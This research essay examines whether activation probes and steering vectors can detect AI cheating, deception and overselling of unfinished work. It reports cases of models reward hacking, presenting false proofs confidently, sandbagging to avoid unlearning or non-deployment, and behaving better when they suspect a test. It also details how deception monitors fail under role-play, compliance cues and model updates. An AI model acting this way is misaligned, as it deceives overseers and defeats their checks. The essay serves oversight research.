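Mythos Preview showed a similar pattern when it tried to prove an inequality that could not be proved as stated. It soon identified the problem as underspecified but still attempted a real proof, and activation of the "desperate" vector rose as it got stuck. Activation fell when the model settled on a trivial case, with the free variables set to zero, and rose again when the model briefly questioned whether this would work. At the end, activation of the "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors rose as the model confidently presented an incorrect proof.

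The "desperate" vector could be tracking how badly the work is going, which makes cheating more likely, rather than an intention to cheat. It begins to rise when a test or a proof fails, before the model has considered any shortcut, and an honest model facing the same task would meet the same failures. The vector's later fall could be relief at having found a way to cheat, but a genuine solution might also bring it down.

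Another of Anthropic's cases supports this reading. Mythos Preview had to answer a simple question with a tool that returned no output. Over 847 attempts, it tried increasingly strange workarounds, and the "desperate" signal gradually rose. It finally drafted an apology for being unable to answer. An alarm for desperation would have correctly identified a model in difficulty, but an operator who took the alarm as a sign of a false report would have been wrong.

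The vectors also provide limited evidence about intent, because they respond to the emotions of any character in the text, including the user, and mostly reflect what is relevant to the next few words. The steering results show that the state represented by "desperate" can push the model towards a hack, but they don't establish whether the model planned it, since pressure can cause a choice without any planning.

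A better test would match runs by the number of failures so far, then compare those in which the model hacks the task with those in which it admits it can't solve it. If the "desperate" marker is equally high in both just before the choice, it measures difficulty. Researchers could also compare how far the marker falls after a hack and after a genuine fix. A marker that measures only difficulty would still be useful. Anthropic says that signs of negative emotion sometimes helped it find and correct badly framed training tasks.

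### Suppressing awareness of evaluation

If a model behaves well only because it suspects it is being tested, suppressing that suspicion should make it behave worse. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reported experiments of this kind in 2025, and Anthropic repeated them on an early version of Mythos Preview.

The researchers built three vectors from matched pairs of prompts. The first contrasted an agent that realises it is being tested with one that does not, the second contrasted monitored outputs with unmonitored ones, and the third contrasted an agent that behaves differently when observed with one that does not. They subtracted each vector at a strength of 0.1, roughly the highest they could use without noticeably odd or broken outputs.

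Anthropic reports that suppressing the model's awareness of being tested moderately increased misaligned behaviour in its simulated audits and made the model mention being tested less often. The largest increase was in cooperation with people seeking to misuse the model. Deception rose slightly, but only because of marginal changes in the ratings, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Even with this suppression, the model misbehaved less than the unmodified Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

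The rise in misuse has two possible explanations. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's discussion of a similar result for that earlier model. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in realistic conditions than tests suggest. Alternatively, wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, so the same suspicion would also protect against misuse in real use. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could collect realistic misuse requests that do not make the model suspect a test and see whether it complies without steering.

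The small effect on deception is weak evidence that suspicion of a test did not keep the model honest in these audits. The evidence is weak partly because the suppression may have been incomplete. thezvi notes that steering Opus 4.6 reduced the awareness it expressed but had much less effect on its unspoken awareness. The result also does not settle whether grader awareness, a narrower state, leads a model to oversell its work.

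A later model, Claude Mythos 5, may offer more direct evidence. According to Digital Applied (2026), the model's system card reports hidden grader awareness in about 24% of training episodes in programming environments with a high risk of grader hacking. This awareness reportedly affected how the model presented its work, through hedging and displays of transparency, but not the code itself. That would closely match apparent-success-seeking, but this second-hand account from a company's website deserves less weight than Anthropic's own description of the experiment.

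### When a feature's effect changes

The result of a causal test on one version of a model may not hold for the next. During Mythos Preview's post-training, cheating rose while the effects of individual features changed.

Invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose that a feature's contribution to cheating is its activity multiplied by its effect per unit.

| Version | Activity | Effect per unit | Contribution to cheating |
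|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 2 | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| Later | 3 | −0.1 | −0.3 |

A monitor that recorded only the feature's activity would report a 50% increase and raise an alarm, even though the feature had begun to discourage cheating slightly. A feature can keep responding to the same kind of text while its effect on the output reverses.

Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion vectors responded somewhat similarly before and after post-training. Their activity in the two versions of the model had a correlation across vectors of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally challenging ones. But the researchers used the same vectors for both versions and assumed that the vectors had kept their meaning. Even if activity is stable, the effects on behaviour may not be, so developers would need to repeat the steering tests for each new version.

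The rise in cheating is hard to interpret. Anthropic notes that the transcripts it used to compare the pretrained and post-trained models might already have contained subtle signs of misconduct, which the pretrained model could have continued. It also notes that the pretrained model has no clear natural behaviour as a programming agent.

### Changing the prompt

A simpler way to test a motive is to change the model's input, which requires no access to activations and avoids pushing them to unnatural values. This works best when two explanations predict different behaviour after the change.

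In one test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, DeepSeek's R1 had to answer maths questions. It found a document saying that if it scored above 50%, its developers would remove its knowledge of arithmetic instead of deploying it. R1 sometimes scored below the limit on purpose. When the threat applied to scores below 50% instead, it fell short in only 5 of 432 runs, which shows that it could do better.

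R1's written reasoning suggested confusion, although this behaviour looks like self-preservation. According to the start of the prompt, the developers wanted to see whether the model could be deployed, and according to the document, a high score would prevent deployment. R1 could have concluded that the developers wanted it to score low.

The experimenters tried to remove this confusion in two ways without telling R1 to do its best. In one version, they deleted the opening statement, added a note that the section on consequences was for developers only, and lengthened the document. In another, they moved the section to a record of past edits and wrote there that the policy still applied but that the model should not have seen it. Underperformance largely disappeared. A model trying to avoid the consequences would still have had a reason to score low, so the result favours confusion as the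 explanation for R1's underperformance.

The same two changes worked on OpenAI's o3, and the experimenters first concluded that confusion explained nearly all of its underperformance as well. A researcher who had worked on earlier tests of o3 disagreed. In those tests, o3 underperformed when a high score would mean losing deployment or knowledge, but not when the consequence was unrelated. The experimenters replied that only a threat to deployment conflicted with the opening statement, so confusion would also produce this pattern.

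The critic then presented results from 200 runs of each variation. In many versions without the opening statement, o3 still underperformed when the document listed unlearning or non-deployment as a consequence, but did not significantly underperform when the consequences were unrelated. The experimenters accepted that this answered their objection.

| Change to the prompt | If the model is confused | If it wants to avoid the consequence |
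|---|---|---|
| Ask for its best performance | Less underperformance | Perhaps less, if it also wants to obey |
| Keep the opening statement but threaten something unrelated | Normal score | Normal score |
| Remove the opening statement but keep the threat | Normal score | Underperformance |

Only the last change clearly separates the explanations. The critic claimed only that confusion could not explain all of o3's underperformance, and the evidence supports this. The critic also warned that some combination of prompt changes will make almost any misbehaviour disappear, so its disappearance is not enough to clear a model of bad intent. R1 showed the opposite problem. When asked for its best performance, it still underperformed in 50 of 143 runs, and sometimes acknowledged the request before reasoning its way around it. A change that seems to remove confusion may therefore fail to do so.

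Editing a prompt to change one factor can unintentionally change another. Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had to find a secret number using hints that were right only 70% of the time. It could also discover which file held the answer, and it cheated in 76.8% of runs. When the experimenters presented the task as a casual game instead of an evaluation, the rate fell to 56.5%. But the new wording also led the model to treat the task as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which probably encouraged it to open the file, so the effect of being evaluated may be larger than this difference. When the hints were always right, the model cheated only a little, which suggests that the difficulty of the task caused much of the cheating.

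The experimenters then asked Kimi whether opening the file had been legitimate. It said yes 80% of the time when asked in the same conversation, but never when shown the run and asked about it in the third person. Prompting alone cannot show which judgement, if either, the model had made when it opened the file. Applying a probe for recognised cheating at that moment, then running a steering test, could help to answer that.

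## Testing whether a marker works on new cases

A steering test shows that a marker affects the model's behaviour in the transcripts where researchers tried it, but the marker may still fail on other tasks, other forms of deception or another model. A high score on held-out examples from the training dataset is little evidence that it will work elsewhere. Natarajan and colleagues trained a separate probe on each of ten deception datasets, and nine of the probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on unseen examples from the same dataset. However, a probe trained on the usual pair of honest and deceptive prompts averaged only 0.689 across the ten datasets and scored 0.374 on one of them, worse than guessing.

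Averages over new datasets can also mislead. Three of the five deception probes that Bajwa and Poesio trained had an AUROC of 1.000 on data like the training data. On two new datasets combined, the best probe reached 0.722. Four of the five probes scored above 0.95 on one of these datasets, but none exceeded 0.706 on the other, which involved role-play. In the easier dataset, as in the training data, honest and deceptive answers had the same words and only the system prompt differed, whereas in the role-play dataset the deception was in the content of the answer.

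A failure is easier to explain if the test changes as little as possible at once.

| Test | What stays fixed | What changes | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction to deceive | The scenario and the detector | Whether a prompt asked for deception | The detector finds instructed lies and misses spontaneous ones |
| Shared persona | The question and the system prompt | Whether the answer is true | True answers no longer score as more honest |
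| Reversed cue | The probe | A cue that usually goes with truth now goes with falsehood | The score follows the cue |
| Identical wording | The words of the answer | Whether the model knows better | The marker does no better than a random direction |
| Kind of deception | The model, the layer and the training facts | The type of deception | The marker works on some types only |
| New model version | The probe, the threshold and the prompts | The model | False alarms or missed cases increase |

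### Deception without an instruction

Much of the training data for deception probes comes from models instructed to deceive. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, July 2026) tests whether such a probe also works on a model without that instruction. In the paper's scenarios, the system prompt gives the model sensitive information, such as an internal report of a security breach, and a user asks a related question. A truthful answer discloses the information, and a deceptive one hides or distorts it. The probe is a logistic regression on a middle-layer activation at the end of the answer.

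The marker had an AUROC of 0.94 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.98 on Llama 3.3 70B. But only 271 of the 2,979 deceptive answers in the 8B model's test were spontaneous, and only 122 of 2,928 in the 70B model's. The rest came from prompts with an added instruction to deceive.

The researchers then scored the two groups separately. They compared each deceptive answer with a truthful answer to the same scenario, so that differences between scenarios could not inflate the detector's score. This paired AUROC was between 0.90 and 1.00 for instructed deception, but much closer to chance for spontaneous deception.

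| Model | Detector trained on the model's own answers | Detector trained on prewritten answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.72 | 0.53 |

At its working threshold, the detector flagged 9% of the smaller model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the larger model's (two or three of 122 answers).

#### How pooling hides the failure

If a share w of the deceptive answers is instructed, the random deceptive answer in an AUROC comparison is instructed with probability w. When both groups face the same truthful answers, it follows that

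pooled AUROC = w × (AUROC on instructed cases) + (1 − w) × (AUROC on spontaneous cases)

Suppose that 950 of 1,000 deceptive answers are instructed and the detector has an AUROC of 0.99 on them, but only 0.55 on the 50 spontaneous ones. The pooled figure is

0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.55 ≈ 0.97

If the detector became perfect on spontaneous lies, the pooled figure would rise only to 0.99, so it says almost nothing about them.

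A detector that was perfect on instructed lies but performed at chance on spontaneous ones would have a pooled AUROC of 0.95 for the smaller model and 0.98 for the larger, based on the study's counts. These values are close to the headline results, but the match is only approximate because the separate figures for each type of lie come from paired comparisons and the pooled figures do not.

Pooling answers to different kinds of prompt can also raise a detector's AUROC if the detector recognises the prompt. In *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), one score for detecting deception in a Qwen model had an AUROC of 0.732 on answers to prompts that did not request falsehoods. Adding answers to prompts that did request them raised the AUROC to 0.793, partly because the score then also distinguished between the prompts.

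#### The lies that the detector missed

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues do not take the result as strong evidence that their detector is broken, because the spontaneous lies it missed were subtle. The model misled by omission, euphemism, selective framing or invented detail. In one case, according to an internal memo, the model had been programmed to suppress news from certain outlets. When asked about recent changes, the model mentioned "adjustments" that would provide "a more curated experience". The detector gave this answer a 0.10 probability of being a lie and the truthful answer 0.06.

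Some of the labels are also debatable. In another case, both answers admitted in nearly the same words that explosives had passed through a checkpoint, and the detector gave both 0.09. A careful reader might classify these answers the same way, so a detector can hardly separate them.

The spontaneous lies therefore differed from the instructed ones in their subtlety as well as in the lack of an instruction, so the split cannot show which difference made the detector fail. Researchers could find out by instructing a model to mislead as subtly as it does unprompted. Either way, the result suggests that apparent success will also be hard to detect, because the model in Greenblatt's asynchronous case used euphemism and selective framing to make unfinished work sound complete.

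### Detecting deception and controlling it

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, September 2026) tested transfer between the two kinds of deception, in both directions, on Llama 3.1 70B. Every system prompt contained a scenario and a true fact, and the user asked about that fact. The instructed prompts told the model to be honest, to fabricate something or to omit the fact. The spontaneous prompts only gave the model an incentive to deceive, and GPT-4.1 Mini judged whether it had done so.

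| Probe trained on | Probe tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception | Instructed deception | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous deception | Instructed deception | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous deception | Spontaneous deception | 0.981 |
| Instructed deception | Spontaneous deception | 0.918 |

Probes trained on spontaneous deception transferred almost perfectly to instructed deception, while probes trained on instructed deception lost some accuracy in the other direction. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that can find them also finds the obvious ones. Another suggestion is that the judge's imperfect labels kept the probe from relying on details of one setting. Probes trained on instructed deception may also have learned to detect the instruction itself, which perfectly predicts the label in the instructed data and is absent from the spontaneous data.

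The 0.918 result is far better than the July results. The spontaneous lies in Luikham's test may have been more blatant. The test also did not pair answers to the same scenario, so some of the signal could come from the scenarios. Scenario differences probably explain little of the gap, because a probe trained and tested on spontaneous cases reached only 0.604 at the last token of the prompt, when the model has read the scenario but written nothing.

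Telling fabrication from omission was harder. One probe was trained on instructed examples to classify answers as honest, fabricated or omitting information. On the spontaneous data, it correctly classified 99.5% of honest answers, but only 39% of omissions and 16% of fabrications. Even when this kind of probe was trained on spontaneous cases, it correctly classified only 77% of omissions, compared with 92.5% of fabrications.

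Luikham also compared the average directions for deception in the two settings. At the answer tokens, their cosine similarity was 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 for unrelated directions. At a cosine of 0.5, a quarter of each direction's squared length lies along the other, so the two settings share a component but still differ considerably.

The advantage was reversed for steering. The scores below are the judge's ratings of deception from 0 to 100, before and after steering with a direction from the other setting.

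| Direction taken from | Applied to | Kind of deception | Direction subtracted | Direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed cases | Spontaneous prompts | Fabrication | 6 → 1 | 6 → 85 |
| Instructed cases | Spontaneous prompts | Omission | 50 → 17 | 50 → 76 |
| Spontaneous cases | Instructed prompts | Fabrication | 93 → 38 | 0 → 22 |
| Spontaneous cases | Instructed prompts | Omission | 80 → 40 | 1 → 81 |

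For instructed prompts, subtraction started from the prompts that asked for deception and addition from those that asked for honesty.

The best activations for detection and for steering also came from different positions. Probes mostly worked best on the answer, but the directions that steered best came from the last token of the prompt, where the probe for spontaneous deception had almost failed. A researcher who kept only the activations that gave good detection would have discarded the best ones for steering, so a detector's success at one position does not show where to intervene.

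Spontaneous fabrication was rare, which makes some of the steering results uncertain. Subtracting the instructed direction made the model honest in 97% of the scenarios where it had fabricated without steering, and subtracting the spontaneous direction did so in 86%. Random directions also did so in 35%, so simply disrupting the model had a sizeable effect. The study covers a single model, and the judge sometimes counted an answer as an omission only because it lacked a detail the user did not need.

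### Role-play and misleading cues

A model playing a flat-earther writes false sentences that fit its role. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) used such roles to find out what existing probes were detecting. They wrote prompts for 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts. Five exist in the real world, such as an astrologer, five are fictional, such as a Party member from Orwell's *1984*, and five are historical, such as a medieval physician. Each prompt described the persona without stating its beliefs or telling the model how to answer.

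Each persona got about 100 yes-or-no questions that it should answer incorrectly. Three models, Llama 3.3 70B and two from the Gemma family, answered each question in a short sentence, once as the persona and once as an ordinary assistant. The researchers kept a question only if all three models gave the expected answers, and checked the results by hand, which left 8,916 responses. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant. This definition is debatable, because an actor reading a false line is not usually lying, but it makes clear what the marker should detect.

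In this first version, the system prompt reveals the label because every false answer follows a persona prompt. The researchers therefore made a second version that places both answers after the same persona prompt. A probe that tracks whether an answer is true should score about the same on both versions.

They also built three datasets in which a common companion of truth goes with falsehood instead:

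- **Likelihood:** Examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the model becomes more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.
- **Persona belief:** The persona privately holds a false belief, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but the prompt does not tell it to say so.
- **Compliance:** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, and the wrong answer, "[11]", obeys it.

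The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. An AUROC near 0 means the probe ranked false answers as more truthful than true ones.

| Probe's training data | Separate prompts | Same persona prompt | Compliance reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after an honest or dishonest instruction | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The same contrast, with a direction found by principal component analysis | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
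| Role-play with a motive to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and deceptive answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false facts as plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| True and false facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Facts in a chat, plus instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

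The probe in the top row follows the method that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used to detect concealed insider trading, and its score fell by 0.42 when both answers had the same prompt. The score of the probe based on "Did you lie?" fell by 0.57. Reversing likelihood or persona belief caused fewer failures, but every probe from earlier work failed at least one of the three tests.

The compliance results matter most for apparent success. When an agent honestly reports that it hasn't finished a task, it admits that it hasn't followed the user's instruction. A probe that detects disobedience instead of dishonesty could therefore flag this report and miss a false claim of success. Natarajan and colleagues describe a similar error in a model given the role of a Boeing spokesperson who should protect the company's reputation. The standard probe flagged the model's truthful answer about software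 faults as deceptive, but a probe trained on prompts about overt lies classified it correctly.

#### Repairs that helped

The bottom row of the table shows the probe that von Klinski and colleagues propose. Its training data includes true and false statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, along with their negations. It also includes questions for which a system prompt instructs the model to answer wrongly. The researchers supply a right and a wrong answer to each question and label them by the facts, so the answer that follows the instruction, and is therefore more likely, is labelled false.

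Putting plain facts into a chat format and reading the activation at the end of the turn raised the score under a shared persona prompt from 0.607 to 0.885, which was much of the total improvement. On the compliance test, the questions that demanded a wrong answer made the main difference. The perfect score on that test is unsurprising, because the researchers designed the training data to remove compliance as a cue. The 0.976 under the persona prompt is better evidence that the marker works on new cases, since the training data contained no personas.

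Removing the known cues may still leave others. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three reversals almost perfectly but scored 0.171 under a shared persona prompt. The tests also use single questions, but a model may drift into a role over a long conversation.

Training probes on broader data may also help them work on new cases. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on 28 families of examples, and adding data improved the probes' detection of sabotage in three models. In SHADE-Arena, where agents secretly pursue a side task, the strongest probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agents' actions. But the agents were instructed to pursue the side task. In a second environment with longer runs, the researchers also had to ask specifically about a hidden side task to avoid false alarms, which requires knowing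 what to look for.

### When a lie and an honest answer use the same words

A detector can also score well by recognising phrases. One dataset in Liars' Bench, a collection of lies by open-weight models, contains cases where a model falsely denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that 125 of Llama 3.3 70B's 139 lies in this dataset were denials. Checking only whether the reply denied knowledge gave an AUROC of 0.916, without reading any activations.

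They then restricted the test to replies consisting of the sentence "I do not know the answer." For Llama, this left 78 lies and 112 honest replies. For comparison, they scored the same replies with 1,000 random directions and recorded the range of the middle 95% of results. The results for directions built from honest and deceptive role-play fell inside that range, so these directions' earlier results had probably reflected differences in wording.

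A direction for knowledge did better, separating lies from identically worded honest replies on two models and narrowly on a third, but it failed on the fourth. The researchers built it by contrasting questions the model could answer with questions nobody could answer, such as ones about private details of real places, and following each with the same scripted denial.

The lies and honest replies still answered different questions, so keeping the wording the same does not rule out an effect of topic. The labels are also imperfect. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found errors in this part of the benchmark. They also warn that models trained to lie may not hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about, in which case a probe that does not flag the reply as a lie may be correct.

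### One signal or several

If all deception shared one internal signal, a single probe could detect every kind. Natarajan and colleagues tested whether it does, using 16 types of deception, including exaggeration, evasion, concealment, forgery and partial truth. For each type, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote an honest and a deceptive system prompt, and the researchers trained a probe on the pair. They used the same model (Gemma 2 9B), layer and facts for every probe.

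Across the ten deception datasets, the standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single replacement averaged 0.721, and choosing the best of the 16 probes separately for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. The largest gain was on questions where the model is under pressure to contradict known facts. On these, the probe for dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697, compared with 0.374 for the standard probe.

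That larger gain is partly a selection effect, because the researchers used the test results to choose each probe, and the best of 16 noisy scores is usually an overestimate. They checked this by choosing the probe on half of each dataset and testing it on the other half. The chosen probe came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so much of the advantage seems to be real.

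A stricter test is whether the type of deception predicts which probe works best. The researchers created a new dataset for each type and ran all the probes on it. The probe trained for that type ranked in the top three in 8 of 16 cases and beat the standard probe in 12. If the 16 probes were ranked at random, the matching probe would be in the top three in about three cases, so matching helps. But in half the cases, at least three probes trained for other types did better, and on evasion, hoaxes and forgery many of the probes scored highly.

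The probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies also had closely correlated scores, averaging 0.85, which suggests that they detect largely the same thing. A looser group, with an average correlation of 0.53, included the probes for concealment, partial truth and overt lies. The counterfeit probe belonged to no group. These patterns fit a few overlapping signals better than one universal signal or 16 separate ones. The cosine of about 0.5 that Luikham found between settings also supports this interpretation.

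An agent that seeks apparent success may exaggerate what it finished and conceal what it skipped, but the probes for those behaviours fall into different groups. A monitor might therefore need at least two probes, each with its own false alarms. These results come from one fairly small model tested in conversations, and the researchers do not know whether they hold for agents that use tools.

### False statements and overselling

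Most of these tests concern false statements, so they are only indirect evidence about apparent-success-seeking. Overselling often works through omission and emphasis, which even a perfect detector of false statements could miss. The *Telling FIBS* definition explicitly excludes statements that are misleading but true, and the persona questions all have yes-or-no answers.

Omission is also harder to label. In one scenario from Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, a museum curator asks whether the collection is ready for a gala. The model has information that a prized vase is probably counterfeit, but it replies that preparations are going smoothly and praises a new desk. GPT-4o classed this reply as truthful under a simple definition of deception, but as deceptive under a definition that covered attempts to create an unsupported belief.

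Switching from the simpler definition of deception to the broader one raised the measured rate from 57.5% to 74% on 200 answers from a model whose training had put it under pressure to deceive. The two definitions disagreed on 33 answers, and a person who did not know the verdicts agreed with the broader one on 28 of them. In a test labelled with the simpler definition, most of those 28 would have counted as honest, and a probe that flagged them as deceptive would have scored lower.

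Markers of reward hacking are closer to the target behaviour, although Wilhelm and colleagues tested theirs only on new mixtures of the same fine-tuning data. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) reports that steering with directions taken from agents writing code also reduced reward hacking on tasks in ordinary language. To limit side effects, the steering acts only when an activation passes a threshold along the direction. This is encouraging evidence about controlling reward hacking on new tasks, but given the split that Luikham found, detecting it there would need a separate test.

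### The same threshold on new data and new models

A marker can rank new cases well and still be useless at the threshold its users have set. Al Zami and colleagues found that a standard probe at Llama's middle layer ranked the lies in the denied-knowledge dataset well but flagged none of them at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary answers. Even when they set the threshold separately for each dataset, again at 1% false alarms, none of the six detectors they compared caught half the lies on any model.

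Detectors can also raise more false alarms on new data. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues set their detectors to catch 90% of lies. When tested on data similar to their training data, the detectors wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of truthful answers for all but the smallest models. For Qwen models, that rate rose above 30% when the detectors had been trained on a different collection of lies.

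Updating the model can have a similar effect even when the prompts stay the same. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied probes that flag harmful prompts. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with an updated public version without changing the probe or threshold. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. The largest increase was from 1.01% to 15.12%, yet AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058.

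This can happen because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve and the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above their mean, so it flags 1% of harmless prompts. If an update raises every score, harmful or harmless, by 1.3 standard deviations, the order stays the same. But the threshold is now 1.03 standard deviations above the harmless mean, so it flags about 15% of harmless prompts.

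Rescoring a stored set of harmless prompts with the new model and setting a new threshold returned the false-positive rate to its target in all nine comparisons of the first phase. This needs no new labels, but it cannot restore a signal that the update has weakened. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) reports large drops in AUROC after 43% of updates by LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that needs relatively little computing power. Such drops followed fewer than 1% of updates that only stored the model's numbers less precisely, using a method designed to protect its activations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about reusing a probe on a successor trained on another model's outputs. The kind of update evidently matters, so a probe that works on one new version may fail on the next.

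Training a model against a marker can also make the marker less informative.

### A checklist for a claimed marker

The first four items test whether the marker detects apparent success at all, and the last two test whether anyone could rely on it in practice.

1. Held-out tasks. The test should use tasks, and preferably types of task, that played no part in choosing the marker, its layer or its threshold. Results for each dataset should appear separately as well as in an average.

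2. Spontaneous cases. Researchers should score these on their own and compare them with honest work on the same tasks under the same prompts. They should also state how many cases there were, since a handful cannot support a precise rate.

3. Honest failures. The test needs work that failed and a report that says so, and the marker should score these cases low. The ordinary failures of Beigi and colleagues are not enough, because their label does not cover what the model reported.

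4. A text-only baseline. A simple classifier and a capable model should each try to make the same judgement from the transcript alone. The CHIVE experiments, in which interpretability tools added nothing to the transcript, show why this comparison is necessary. Cases with identical wording provide a stricter version where researchers can find them.

5. A stated false-alarm rate. The rate should apply to whole runs, at a threshold chosen on separate data, and the recall at that threshold should accompany it. AUROC alone is not enough, as Zhang and colleagues found when a probe with an AUROC of 0.979 caught 18.9% of false reports at a 1% rate per turn. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), which compares types of lie, acknowledges this need but leaves strict thresholds to later work.

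6. A new model version. Researchers should first apply the old marker and threshold unchanged, then reset the threshold on known honest work and measure recall again on labelled cases. If they also claim that the marker causes the behaviour, they should repeat the steering test, because a feature's effect can change during training while its activity looks much the same.
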